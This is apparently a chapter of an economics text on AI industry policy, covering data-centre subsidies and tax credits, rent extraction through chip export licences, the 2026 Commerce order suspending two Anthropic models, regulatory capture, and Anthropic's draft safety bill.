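Subsidising the customer does not avoid the problem. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) models a subsidy for a firm that uses a developer's system and could later switch to a rival's. In some conditions, a small subsidy benefits everyone. In others, the developer raises its fee by more than the subsidy, so the customer ends up paying more. This happens when, without the subsidy, the developer would have kept its fee low so that the customer gained experience with its system and became less likely to switch.

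### OpenAI's request and the "backstop"

In October 2025 OpenAI asked for a subsidy that would reach developers more directly. Chris Lehane, its chief global affairs officer, wrote to the White House science office suggesting that it work with Congress to extend the 35% chip tax credit to AI data centres, server makers and electricity grid parts (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Asks US to Expand Chips Tax Credit to AI Data Centers*, 2025). He argued that this would lower the cost of capital and attract private investment. He also proposed grants, loans and loan guarantees, which could go to suppliers of copper, aluminium and other materials (SiliconANGLE, 2025).

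OpenAI's proposal would have considerably changed the federal tax treatment of data centres. The Congressional Research Service's *Energy Tax Benefits for Data Centers* had found that the tax code offered them no unique benefits, although they could claim some general ones. Under the proposal, a data centre with $10 billion of qualifying costs would earn a $3.5 billion credit. OpenAI's competitors could also claim the credit. Where another company owned the data centre OpenAI used, OpenAI would gain only if the owner charged it less.

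On 5 November Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, told an interviewer that the government could provide a "backstop" for financing chips. Warren (2026), a letter to OpenAI from the Democratic senator Elizabeth Warren, reports that Sam Altman, the chief executive, wrote the next day that OpenAI neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centres, and that David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, ruled out a federal bailout. A day later Altman repeated the request for a wider tax credit, saying that rebuilding American industry would help the whole sector, according to Business Day (2025).

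Altman's two positions are consistent, because a credit and a guarantee expose taxpayers to different risks. A credit costs the government money whether the data centre succeeds or fails, while a guarantee costs it money only if the borrower defaults. The borrower still benefits from the guarantee from the first day. Suppose a developer borrows $10 billion, has a 5% chance of defaulting each year, and would repay only 40% of the debt if it did. Lenders would expect to lose 3% of the loan a year and would add at least that much to the interest rate. A full guarantee would remove this risk for lenders and save the developer at least $300 million a year.

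An expected rescue has a similar effect even if nobody has promised one. If lenders in this example think there is an even chance that the government would repay them in full after a default, they need to add only 1.5%, and the developer saves $150 million a year. Economists call this an **implicit guarantee**. This subsidy doesn't appear in the budget, and it lasts as long as lenders expect a rescue. A public refusal such as Sacks's reduces its value only if lenders think the government would still refuse in a crisis.

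A firm can also make a rescue more likely by making its own failure more damaging to others. Warren suggested in an earlier letter, published by the Senate Banking Committee (2025), that OpenAI might be doing this deliberately. By her account in January 2026, OpenAI had committed to spending about $1.4 trillion over eight years, and almost $100 billion had been borrowed, much of it by partners, for data centres to serve OpenAI. But an ambitious firm that expected no rescue might have signed the same contracts. It would be better evidence if lenders charged OpenAI's partners less than equally risky borrowers, but the earlier letter contained no such evidence.

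By late 2026 Congress had not granted OpenAI's request. The credit still applies only to facilities whose primary purpose is making chips or chip-making equipment, according to Holland & Knight's *Section 48D Deadline Is Near*. Two bills that Leddy described would widen it, but only to chip materials and manufacturing in space. To qualify for the existing credit, projects must begin construction by 31 December 2026. The Legal 500's *Post-Election Tax Outlook* (2026) reported on 26 November that an extension had support in both parties and might pass with a government funding bill in December, though a lack of urgency could delay it.

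When the credit became law, official forecasters expected it to cost $24.3 billion by 2031. Their later figures imply a cost of more than $70 billion, even if the credit expires on time. The Cato Institute estimates that a permanent credit would cost between $125 billion and $325 billion over ten years.

### State tax exemptions

US states already give data centres large subsidies. In April 2026, 37 states offered them some incentive, according to TechRadar's *Tax breaks for AI infrastructure face growing scrutiny across states*. A common incentive is an exemption from sales tax on servers and other equipment.

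Texas exempts a data centre from its 6.25% sales tax for up to 15 years if the building has at least 100,000 square feet, the operator invests $200 million within five years, and the project creates 20 jobs that pay above the local average. A project with $500 million of investment and 40 jobs qualifies for 20 years. Any firm that meets the conditions can apply, so the cost has risen with the AI boom. National Law Review reports that the original cost estimate for the 2014–15 budget was $14.6 million, while the state now expects to lose $3.3 billion in 2028–29. Auditors have reviewed 20 facilities and found that six did not meet the conditions.

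Virginia's forecast missed by even more. Legislators in 2008 expected their exemption to cost up to $1.54 million a year, and it now costs about $1.6 billion, according to Mountain Media News' *Senators propose phasing out data center tax credit, House budget keeps it*. In the 2025 fiscal year, operators reported 1,610 net new jobs and $33.2 billion of exempt purchases. At Virginia's 5.3% tax rate, the state lost about $1.1 million in revenue for each job. This figure may overstate the cost per job because the count may leave out construction workers, who hold most of the jobs connected with the industry. It also excludes the more than $2 billion that data centres contribute in local taxes, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Virginia Lawmakers Deadlocked on Data Center Tax Incentive* (2026). But the calculation credits the exemption with every job, including any that would have been created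 without it, which lowers the estimated cost per job.

The industry's trade association said that ending the exemption would "effectively halt investment" in Virginia, according to AP (2026). Collins (2026), in *Torrent of states repeal data center tax exemptions*, reported that repeals could raise the cost of new projects by 7% or more. An increase of that size could easily decide which of two similar states gets a data centre, but it is less likely to stop a company from building at all when demand for computing is growing quickly. An exemption can therefore bring new investment to Virginia without adding much to the national total. If most states offer one, the exemptions partly offset each other and the companies keep the tax savings.

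Several states changed how they tax data centres in 2026. Pennsylvania's legislature voted in late June to repeal its tax breaks (Corbley 2026, *Tax Breaks for Data Centers Are Ending, With More States Revoking Them*). Arizona froze its exemption through 2029 (Priest 2026, *Data centers dominated 2026 session*). Virginia's senate tried to end the state's exemption early, but the state kept it and taxed data centres' electricity use instead (Taylor 2026, *Virginia Approves First Data Center Power Tax but Keeps Billion-Dollar Incentive*).

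Repealing a subsidy can create a rent if existing recipients keep it. On 9 November, Texas legislators filed at least five bills to repeal the state's tax exemption for data centres, for the session that begins in January. HB 167 would let the 138 facilities already certified keep their exemptions until they expire. New competitors would pay a tax that established operators have avoided for years, so a subsidy open to all would become a privilege of incumbents. The senate's bill, SB 293, would end every exemption at once, according to its author, and 23 of the 31 current and incoming senators had signed it by that evening. Washington State did the reverse of HB 167 by ending its exemption for replacement equipment in existing data centres but keeping it for new data centres.

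### Public computing programmes and the case for subsidy

Some governments subsidise the use of computers more directly. The Chinese city of Beijing set aside 100 million yuan a year (about $14 million) for firms that provide large AI models, and paid up to 30% of their computing costs. Shenzhen offered 500 million yuan a year and paid up to 50%. These terms come from a 2024 report cited by Qian and colleagues. At the maximum rates, Beijing's budget would support about 333 million yuan of computing a year, and Shenzhen's about 1 billion. These sums are small beside the cost of frontier training, so the programmes matter more to firms that adapt models or train smaller ones. A fixed budget limits the public cost, but officials must ration the money if too many firms apply. The European Union's AI Factories programme instead supports access to computing infrastructure.

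The best economic argument for such programmes is that research benefits people who do not pay for it. Suppose a project costs $100 million, would earn its developer $80 million, and would give other researchers knowledge worth $50 million. No firm would undertake it alone, but a $20 million subsidy would make it go ahead and leave society $30 million better off. The developer earns no rent, because it needs the whole $20 million. Asad Ramzanali of Vanderbilt University similarly told a congressional hearing in April 2026 that public money should go to work that neither a single company nor the industry would do alone (Broadband Breakfast, *Industry Leaders Urge Congress to Boost Chip Policy to Win AI Race*, 2026).

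Academics and small firms have a good claim under that principle. University researchers can rarely pay for large experiments, and they usually publish what they find. Some test commercial models for dangers the developers may have missed. In a submission to the White House, OpenAI compared computing power to particle accelerators and telescopes, which many scientists need. The comparison is reasonable, even though OpenAI would gain from public spending on access to frontier models. Access for small firms can also weaken the incumbents' advantage, unless a dominant cloud company captures the subsidy by raising prices. Cheaper computing also affects how much care developers take when competing, so wider access does not always improve safety.

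National security can justify a subsidy that adds nothing to the world's supply of chips. Moving a factory from Taiwan to Arizona leaves global capacity unchanged, but it protects American buyers from a blockade or an earthquake in Taiwan. The government needs to pay only the extra cost of building at home, which Tech Times puts at 30% or more. At 30%, a factory that costs $10 billion in Taiwan would cost $13 billion in the United States. A 35% credit would return $4.55 billion, which is $1.55 billion more than the extra cost. That excess would be rent, unless the American factory also cost more to run.

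## When officials demand payment for permission

Firms lobby for subsidies, but they also pay politicians to avoid being made worse off. In *Rent Extraction and Rent Creation in the Economic Theory of Regulation* (1987), the American law professor Fred McChesney explained how officials can profit from this by threatening to tax or regulate away the returns on a firm's own capital, then holding back in exchange for something they want. **Rent extraction** is the practice by which officials obtain payments or concessions by threatening to impose a burden or withhold permission.

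McChesney uses the beer industry as one of his examples. In 1985 nobody was seriously proposing a higher federal beer tax, yet an industry coalition was paying members of the tax-writing committees $2,000 each to appear at its meetings. The head of the brewers' trade association said the brewers wanted to be prepared.

Suppose laboratory A earns $500 million a year, and an official threatens a rule that would cost it $200 million. A spends $30 million on lobbyists and on causes the official favours, the official drops the rule, and A ends the year with $470 million. Laboratory B also earns $500 million, but spends $30 million lobbying for a permit worth $200 million, and ends with $670 million. Each laboratory is $170 million better off than if it had refused to pay. But A has lost $30 million to keep the existing rules, while B has gained $170 million. McChesney's *"Pay to Play" Politics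 Examined* (2002) compares rent-seeking (B's case) to a contract that benefits both parties at consumers' expense, and rent extraction (A's case) to handing a wallet to an armed robber.

### Threats that come to nothing

Outsiders often can't tell rent extraction from rent-seeking. Suppose an official threatens a rule, a laboratory hires lobbyists, and the official never adopts the rule. Several explanations would fit the same lobbying records. The official may have wanted money all along. Illinois legislators called a bill a "fetcher" if its sponsor introduced it only to attract payments from opponents. But the lobbyists may have shown that the rule would not work, or the official may have lacked the votes. The laboratory may also have been defending a privilege that the rule would have ended, such as a tax exemption. Its lobbying would then be rent-seeking, even if the official was also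 extracting rent from it.

Share prices offer a better test. If a threat ends without the firm having paid, its shares should recover what they lost when the official made the threat. *The Petty Larceny of the Police Power* (Sidak, 1998) describes how McChesney applied this test to drug companies that faced price controls under President Clinton's health plan. Their shares lost value after Clinton's election in 1992 and did not recover when his party dropped the plan in September 1994, or when the Republicans won Congress that November. McChesney concluded that the companies had paid to avoid the controls. But other changes in the drug market over those two years could also have kept the shares down. Politicians also seem to collect very little compared with what they threaten to take, which puzzled McChesney himself.

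His evidence from the used-car trade has a similar weakness. Congress ordered the Federal Trade Commission in 1975 to write a rule on used-car warranties, then vetoed the rule in 1982. The car dealers' association gave money to 89% of the legislators who had supported the veto and ran again that year, but to 22% of those who had opposed it. These donations are consistent with a bargain, but the association also had good reason to help legislators who already agreed with it.

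### Why developers are easy to threaten

A frontier developer spends heavily on things it can't take elsewhere. It could sell or move its chips, but not the building or the power connection. A data centre might cost $10 billion and earn $3 billion a year after power and staff costs, with most of that needed to repay investors. If officials threaten to impose a rule costing $2 billion a year, and construction hasn't started, the developer can abandon the project and lose little. Once the data centre is running, the developer will keep it open even under the rule, because it would still earn $1 billion a year. It would therefore pay up to $2 billion a year to stop the rule.

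Officials who demand payment for permission may deter later investment, because developers that expect such demands will build in another country or insist on a higher return before they build. But an official who expects to leave office in two years may not worry much about losing data centres that nobody has planned yet.

A threat is also worth more to officials who have wide discretion. Suppose the rule threatening laboratory A would cost it $200 million but had a 60% chance of failing in court. If a lawsuit cost $10 million, fighting the rule would cost A $90 million on average, so A should pay no more than that to avoid it. Sidak thought that suing would often protect firms better than paying, but a court can do little for a firm if the law lets officials refuse permission for almost any reason. Wide discretion also allows officials to single out one firm, whose rivals then have no reason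 to share its legal costs and may profit from its trouble.

### Chip exports and the government's share

The United States already licenses one input to training. Since 2022 it has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China, and the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security decides who may sell them there. This is a licence in the strict sense because the bureau can refuse permission.

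Nvidia designed a weaker chip, the H20, to stay within the limits. On 9 April 2025 the government told the company that it needed a licence for the H20 too. Nvidia (2025) took a $4.5 billion charge for unsold chips and purchase commitments, which were sunk investments much like a data centre. In July officials said that sales could resume. Newsday (2025) reported that in August Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from Chinese sales of the H20 and a similar AMD chip, and that President Trump had first wanted 20%. He had reportedly told Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, "I want you to pay us as a country something" (Maginative's *NVIDIA and AMD to Give U.S. 15% of China AI‑Chip Revenue*). Nvidia sold $4.6 billion of H20 chips in the quarter to April, and 15% of that would have been $690 million.

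The payment had a doubtful legal basis. The Constitution prohibits taxes on exports, and a federal statute prohibits the bureau from charging for licences, as the Congressional Research Service pointed out. The White House said that the Commerce Department was still working out the legality, according to Tom's Hardware. An official at the bureau told Export Compliance Daily (2025) that the licences did not list the payment as a condition. In late August, Nvidia's finance chief described it only as an "expectation" that no regulation had codified, Fortune (2025) reported. Without a written obligation, Nvidia's main reason to pay would have been its need for more licences later.

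The H200 is a much more powerful chip, and the bureau's default had been to refuse applications to export it to China. In December 2025, after months of lobbying by Huang, Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers. The government's share rose to 25%, and this time officials gave it the legal form of an import tariff. The Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* explains that chips made in Taiwan enter the United States for a security review, and officials collect the tariff before the chips go on to China. The Chinese government reportedly worried that the detour would let Americans tamper with the chips, according to Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200*.

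Lawfare argued that the revenue share is still an illegal fee, because it applies to the sales that the licences authorise. Nvidia has little reason to sue, since it could win in court and then lose its licences. Lawfare suggested other possible plaintiffs, such as rival chipmakers and American customers whose orders the Chinese sales might delay.

In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) formally replaced the presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for chips up to about the H200's level. An exporter must show that its sales to China will not delay American orders, and it may ship no more than half as many of the chips to China as to American customers. An independent laboratory must test the chips, and buyers must screen anyone who uses them remotely. Officials can still refuse a licence when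 all these conditions are met.

Companies asked to ship 3.4 million chips to China between December 2025 and May 2026, and the bureau approved 879,868 of them, according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* (2026). Lau and colleagues reported that none of the approved chips had shipped by May. Chinese firms had held back on their own government's advice, so the American licences were of little use until Beijing also gave permission. An American official confirmed in July that shipments had begun, according to Legis1. The Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) reported that Nvidia then sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter to 25 October.

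The licences soon lost much of their value. On 17 November Nvidia announced that it had stopped shipping these chips to China, without saying why. The day before, the Commerce Department had issued a rule to stop Chinese companies from getting around the export controls by renting restricted chips in overseas data centres or having foreign factories make chips they had designed themselves. The factories now need an American licence to supply these companies, and Samsung and TSMC halted some shipments while they waited for one, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. approved exports of nearly 879,000 advanced AI chips to Chinese firms*. On 23 November Commerce put seven Southeast Asian companies on its Entity List, which restricts what American firms may sell them. Congress is considering adding chip restrictions to the annual defence bill, and one proposal would permanently ban sales of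 the most advanced chips to China.

The H20 payment looks more like rent extraction than the H200 payment. Nvidia had been free to sell the H20 until the government required a licence, so it was paying to recover something it had lost. With the H200, it was paying for a new opportunity it had lobbied for. In both cases the money was meant for the Treasury, whereas McChesney was mostly concerned with payments to politicians' campaigns.

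The payments also have an economic defence, which is that restricting exports creates a rent for whoever gets a licence, and it may be better for that money to go to taxpayers than to Nvidia. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the bureau, argued that controlled H200 sales would strengthen American technology. But a 25% charge does not make a chip less useful to a foreign army, so it reduces the danger only if it makes Chinese firms buy fewer chips. It also gives the government a financial reason to approve more sales. Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi had already complained in August 2025 that the 15% deal on the H20 made American security principles look "negotiable for the right fee", according to Export Compliance Daily.

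### The suspension of Anthropic's models

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop giving foreign nationals access to its two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The order covered foreign nationals living in the United States, including the company's own non-citizen employees, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone but kept its other models available.

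The government did not publish the order, and most of what outsiders know about the reasons for it comes from Anthropic. The company said officials were worried about a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, that could let people use Fable 5 for restricted cybersecurity tasks such as finding flaws in software. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, Anthropic called the problem narrow and said it had received no detailed written support for the government's position. The firm described the order as the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

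The legal basis for the order to Anthropic is also uncertain. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026), Commerce most likely relied on the Export Control Reform Act. The act lets officials tell a company by private letter that it needs a licence for activity that may involve weapons of mass destruction. Officials have often used such letters to stop sales of chip technology to particular Chinese buyers. But the order cut off every foreigner over a cybersecurity concern, and the power does not obviously extend to that.

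When Just Security wrote, Commerce also had not announced how long the suspension would last or what Anthropic had to do to end it. Customers could not tell whether to wait or move to a rival. Some observers suspected that the government was targeting the company, which the Department of War had designated a supply chain risk in February.

The conditions for restoring access would be the best evidence of what officials wanted. Requiring Anthropic to block the jailbreak and prove that the fix worked would suggest a safety decision, while demanding something unrelated, such as better terms on government contracts, would suggest pressure. Test records could also help if they showed that officials found the flaw before deciding to act and tried the same method on other companies' models. Anthropic said other models had the same weakness. If officials knew this and left its rivals alone, they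 were treating Anthropic differently, though they may have had a good reason if Anthropic's models could do more damage without their safeguards.

The order's odd scope is weak evidence of officials' motives. Cutting off only foreigners was a poor remedy, since Americans can use a jailbreak just as easily, but officials who feared an attack may have used export controls because they had no better power. The February designation is also ambiguous, because it could reflect hostility to the company or an earlier concern about its products. Even if officials were hostile, the order would be a punishment rather than rent extraction unless they sought something in return.

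### The case for discretion

Officials need some discretion when risks are new. A legislature can't list every jailbreak in advance, and an agency that had to consult the public before acting might leave a dangerous model on sale for months. Publishing the details of a flaw too early could help attackers. Fixed limits are also easier to work around, as Nvidia did with the H20. EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026) quoted a statement in which Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent process, set out in statute and based on technical facts.

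Discretion makes licensing slower, because officials have to negotiate cases one at a time. The export bureau has lost nearly a fifth of its licensing staff, and its average decision took 76 days in the first half of 2025, up from 38 in 2023, according to Tom's Hardware. Discretion also makes genuine warnings less convincing, because developers and the public have more reason to doubt safety orders if officials sometimes use them to pressure companies.

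The risk of suspension costs developers money even when officials never threaten them. If a laboratory thinks it has a 5% chance each year of a suspension that would cost it $1 billion, its expected loss is $50 million a year, and it would spend up to that amount on political allies in Washington who could remove the risk. The brewers did much the same when they paid legislators before anyone had proposed a tax. Secrecy adds to this cost, because a laboratory that doesn't know why officials suspended a rival can't tell whether better safeguards or better connections would protect it. Officials could reduce the uncertainty without delaying suspensions by publishing their reasons after the developer has fixed the flaw.

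## How firms compete to shape the rules

Firms also lobby over who needs permission under a law, what counts as a violation, and which officials decide. Critics of frontier AI rules often claim that the largest developers are writing them for their own benefit. They call this **regulatory capture**, meaning regulation shaped to serve the regulated firms at the expense of its public purpose.

### Telling capture from influence

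*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defines capture as policy that harms the public interest and results from the industry's influence on policymakers. Good advice about a useless safety test is therefore not capture, even when it comes from a developer. If a legislature drops a test that works because a developer lobbied against it, that is capture. Dropping the same test for lack of money to run it is a policy failure but not capture, even if the developer welcomes the decision.

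Some scholars define capture more broadly. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) quotes the economist Ernesto Dal Bó, for whom capture can be any process by which special interests affect state intervention. That definition would include a developer correctly advising a regulator that a test is useless. The narrower definition avoids this problem but is harder to apply, because people disagree about what the public interest is. Wei and colleagues interviewed policy experts, who named 14 different goals for AI regulation.

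It is also hard to know what legislators would have done without the lobbying. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compared American state bills with foreign rules and developers' voluntary policies up to June 2026. The strictest state bills failed, while modest ones that matched industry practice became law. Capture would produce that pattern, but legislators may also have copied existing practice because they knew developers could follow it, or because nothing stricter had the votes.

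### Why a few firms can outweigh the public

The modern theory of capture began with the Chicago economist George Stigler, who argued in 1971 that industries usually acquire regulation, which then operates mainly for their benefit. Politicians need votes and money, and an industry can supply both in exchange for subsidies or limits on new competitors. Stigler tested the idea on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. Farmers with trucks wanted high limits, while railways that competed with trucks wanted low ones. States with more trucks on farms allowed heavier loads, as did states where railways carried freight over long distances and so faced less competition from trucks.

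Mancur Olson explained in 1965 why small groups are better than large ones at influencing rules. Suppose a licensing rule would transfer $1 billion a year from 100 million customers to five developers. Each developer would gain $200 million a year, and each customer would lose $10. If a $20 million campaign would raise the rule's chance of passing by 20 percentage points, a single developer could expect to gain $40 million a year from it, and would pay for the campaign even if the other four contributed nothing. A customer has only $10 a year at stake and knows her own effort will hardly change the result, so she leaves the work to others. Future entrants are in an even worse position, because companies that don't exist yet can't lobby.

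Olson's reasoning also applies to rules that firms dislike. A safety duty that costs five developers $200 million each and saves 100 million people $20 each is worth twice its cost, but the developers still have far more reason to fight it than any one person has to defend it. The theory therefore predicts that organised firms will have too much influence, but not whether the public will end up with too much regulation or too little.

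Firms that want a rule need a respectable argument for it, and they can get one from people who support the rule on principle. The economist Bruce Yandle described this in 1983, using the example of American laws that closed liquor shops on Sundays. Baptists supported these laws on moral grounds, and bootleggers profited because their legal competitors had to shut. The two groups could support the same laws without ever meeting. This became known as the theory of **bootleggers and Baptists**, in which those who profit from a rule and those who believe in it form a coalition.

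Such a coalition can affect a rule's form as well as its chance of passing. After Congress amended the Clean Air Act in 1977, new coal-fired power stations in effect had to fit scrubbers, which remove sulphur from smoke, even if they burned low-sulphur coal. Environmental groups wanted cleaner air, while producers of high-sulphur coal wanted to keep customers who might otherwise have switched to cleaner coal to meet a pollution limit. A good way to find bootleggers is therefore to look for provisions that raise a firm's profits but add little to the rule's stated purpose.

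The R Street Institute, a think tank that prefers private standards to public regulation, applies Yandle's theory to AI. It casts safety advocates as Baptists and large developers as bootleggers, and accepts that many advocates are sincere. It argues that fierce competition motivates the developers, since the price of generative AI, adjusted for quality, has fallen by about 80% since 2023 and five or six companies have taken turns in the lead. Such competition is a reason to want protection, but the institute's argument also depends on compliance costs falling mainly on smaller firms, and the exemptions in recent American laws largely prevent that.

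The coalition against licensing includes programmers who believe that everyone should be free to inspect and modify a model, and companies that profit from free models. Groups other than developers might also capture an AI regulator. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that technology firms have rarely lobbied for barriers against competitors in recent decades, and that lawyers, media companies, schools and the healthcare industry could pressure a central regulator because AI threatens their income. A licensing agency might then protect these groups from AI in ways that harm developers.

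### What firms contend over

Both market leaders and their challengers lobby over thresholds. While the European Union was negotiating its AI Act, companies pressed for a higher compute threshold and a broad exemption for open-source models, according to experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed. Cédric O, a former French digital minister who had acquired a stake in the young French developer Mistral, lobbied for a provision that would have exempted the company.

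Developers also care about what counts as a violation. A law can punish a developer for taking unreasonable risks, in which case a court or agency decides what was reasonable. It can instead punish a developer only for breaking a safety plan that the developer wrote itself. The second approach is more predictable, but a developer can make compliance easy by promising little. In its Advanced AI Framework, Anthropic (2026) suggested that an agency might act only on a short list of failures, such as a missing report, an evaluator with too little access, or an evaluation that found a significant risk of catastrophe. The agency could not then act on its own judgement of the risk.

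Under such a rule, a developer that can choose and pay its own evaluator has reason to pick a lenient one. Anthropic calls this "evaluator shopping" in its framework and suggests that officials rate evaluators and assign the best ones to developers at random, particularly in high-stakes cases.

The choice of agency matters to firms because they have better relations with some agencies' officials than with others', and because each extra agency with a veto makes a blocked release more likely. If three agencies each had an independent 5% chance of blocking a release, the chance that at least one would block it would be about 14%. The Institute for Law & AI called the export-control order that shut off Anthropic's models in June 2026 a "de facto licensing regime" and concluded that Congress urgently needed to settle how the government should handle such risks.

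**Pre-emption**, the power of federal law to override state law, may be the largest prize for firms. It replaces many sets of duties with one and spares them from lobbying in fifty legislatures. It also deregulates if the federal rule is weaker than the state rules it replaces. Reuters' *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws* (2026) reported that President Trump has urged Congress to pass pre-emption. Many Democrats and some conservatives oppose it. The Texas Republican Chip Roy called it a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

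The package that produced the FRONTIER Act includes a separate pre-emption clause. Saxena reported that it would override state laws on how developers build models, but not laws on how people use them, and that it would lapse after three years unless Congress renewed it. Trahan's office said it would cover a California law that makes developers summarise their training data. The time limit gives Congress a chance to correct a mistake. It also reopens the question every three years, so firms that benefit from the clause would have to keep lobbying to retain it.

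### OpenAI and Anthropic since 2023

OpenAI's position on regulation has changed considerably. In May 2023 its chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate committee that a new agency should license the most capable models and be able to withdraw licences. He also wanted the rules to spare smaller companies. A month later *Time* reported that OpenAI had been lobbying European officials to keep general-purpose systems out of the AI Act's "high-risk" category. In 2024 it opposed California's SB 1047, arguing that frontier safety was a federal matter, and in March 2025 it asked the White House to override state AI laws.

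In June 2026 OpenAI published a framework for federal regulation. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that the framework described pre-emption of state law in far more detail than the thresholds, measurement methods and assessors that the rest of it depended on. If Congress enacted pre-emption first, states could lose their powers to regulate long before the federal system worked.

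On 9 September OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, backed the FRONTIER Act's requirement for third-party audits, but the company did not endorse the whole bill, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. This left OpenAI free to bargain over the rest, including the commerce secretary's power to suspend a model.

Anthropic has more consistently favoured binding rules, but it has also tried to narrow them. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Senate in July 2023 that powerful models should have to pass safety tests before release. A year later the company asked California to cut a proposed new agency from SB 1047, along with the power to penalise developers before any harm occurred. After legislators made many of the changes it wanted, Anthropic said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

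In May 2025 Anthropic lobbied members of Congress against a bill that would have stopped states from regulating AI (Albergotti, 2025, *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump's big bill*). The lobbying angered White House officials. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, argued in the *New York Times* that a ten-year ban on state regulation was "far too blunt an instrument" and asked for a national transparency standard (Quartz, *Anthropic's CEO has a problem with the GOP's push*). The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove the ban, and in September Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53. By June 2026 Amodei wanted to go "beyond transparency to more serious and binding regulation" (Quartz, 2026).

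Meta, Nvidia and some venture investors have mostly been on the other side, in line with their business interests. For years Meta gave away its main models, so a law that held developers responsible for modified copies would have hurt it more than rivals that kept theirs private. Meta opposed SB 1047. In October 2023 Yann LeCun, then its chief AI scientist, accused the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic of attempting regulatory capture.

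Nvidia sells chips to nearly every developer and gains when more of them train models. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in December 2025 that state-by-state regulation would bring the industry to a halt. Nvidia has also quarrelled publicly with Anthropic, which uses its chips, over Anthropic's support for tighter limits on chip exports to China. Those limits reduce Nvidia's sales and hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors.

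The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz invests in many start-ups, which often build on free models. In 2023 it promised money to candidates who opposed "misguided regulatory policy". Later, the firm and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, financed a campaign group opposed to state AI rules.

### Anthropic's draft bill

On 16 October 2026 Politico reported that Anthropic had been showing lawmakers its own draft bill. The bill would require frontier developers to test their models, publish safety frameworks and reports on new models, protect whistleblowers and report critical incidents to the Commerce Department, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*. Evaluators registered with the department would review each developer periodically. They would have 72 hours to report any imminent risk involving biological weapons,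 cyberattacks or models that escape their developer's control.

A spokesperson told Reuters that the bill represented the proposals in the June framework, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. But the framework included a range of options for legislators, and on several points the bill uses one of the weaker ones.

| Question | June framework | October draft |
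|---|---|---|
| When can the government block a model? | When an evaluation finds a significant risk of catastrophe, or when required reports or evaluations are missing or inadequate | Only when disaster is imminent: over 50 people killed or badly hurt, or damage above $1 billion |
| Who can order it? | Options include an agency acting alone or only through a court | A federal judge in Washington, at the Commerce Department's request; no other agency may act |
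| Who pays the evaluators? | Options include public money and a common industry fund | The developer may pay, if the payment does not depend on the result |
| What happens to state law? | States keep their powers unless federal law at least matches the framework's strongest measures | Federal law overrides state and local rules on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting |

The change in who pays matters because an evaluator that wants next year's contract has reason to please the developer, even if its fee does not depend on a particular result. The draft also weakens the evaluator's position by narrowing the grounds for blocking a model. Under the June framework, officials could seek to stop further releases by a developer that denied an evaluator enough access. Under the draft, they could block a model only by showing that a disaster was imminent, although Congress could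 still fine developers that obstruct evaluators.

Mother Jones objected that the threshold for action was very high and that the list of dangers left out some, such as fraud using AI. The law firm Baker Botts pointed out in *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) that no recent incident disclosed by a leading laboratory has caused $1 billion in damage or widespread deaths. That alone doesn't make the threshold too high, since the power exists to prevent harm that has not yet happened. The requirement that the risk be imminent may be the greater obstacle, because a danger can build for months and become obvious only when there is little time to go to court. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the proposal "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, according to CNA.

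Anthropic suggested court enforcement in its June framework, published two days before the export-control order, so the idea cannot have come from the order. But the order gave the company a reason to want a judge involved. It kept Anthropic's two most advanced models offline until 1 July, the day after the government lifted the restrictions, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* Under Anthropic's draft bill, Commerce would probably have had to persuade a court that the flaw in the models' safeguards threatened a disaster. Involving a judge would make it harder for officials to extract payments or concessions from a developer, but it would also slow them down when the danger was real.

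### Two studies of influence

Most evidence about how AI firms influence policy comes from interviews and news reports. Wei and colleagues conducted 17 interviews in January and February 2024, mainly with American experts in government, universities and civil society. They showed each expert a list of ways firms might influence policy and asked which mattered most. In 15 interviews, experts named agenda-setting, in which firms decide which problems and solutions policymakers discuss. Experts named direct advocacy in 13 interviews, influence over academic research in 10, the selective release of information in 9, and donations and gifts in only 4.

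Most of the experts worried that industry influence would weaken regulation too much or prevent it. Only three discussed firms using regulation against competitors, and one of them thought barriers to entry were irrelevant when a training run already cost billions of dollars. Another said developers weren't seeking such barriers because they weren't yet making money from their products. That reason has weakened now that the leading firms earn billions of dollars a year. Most of the experts did not think industry had already captured American AI policy.

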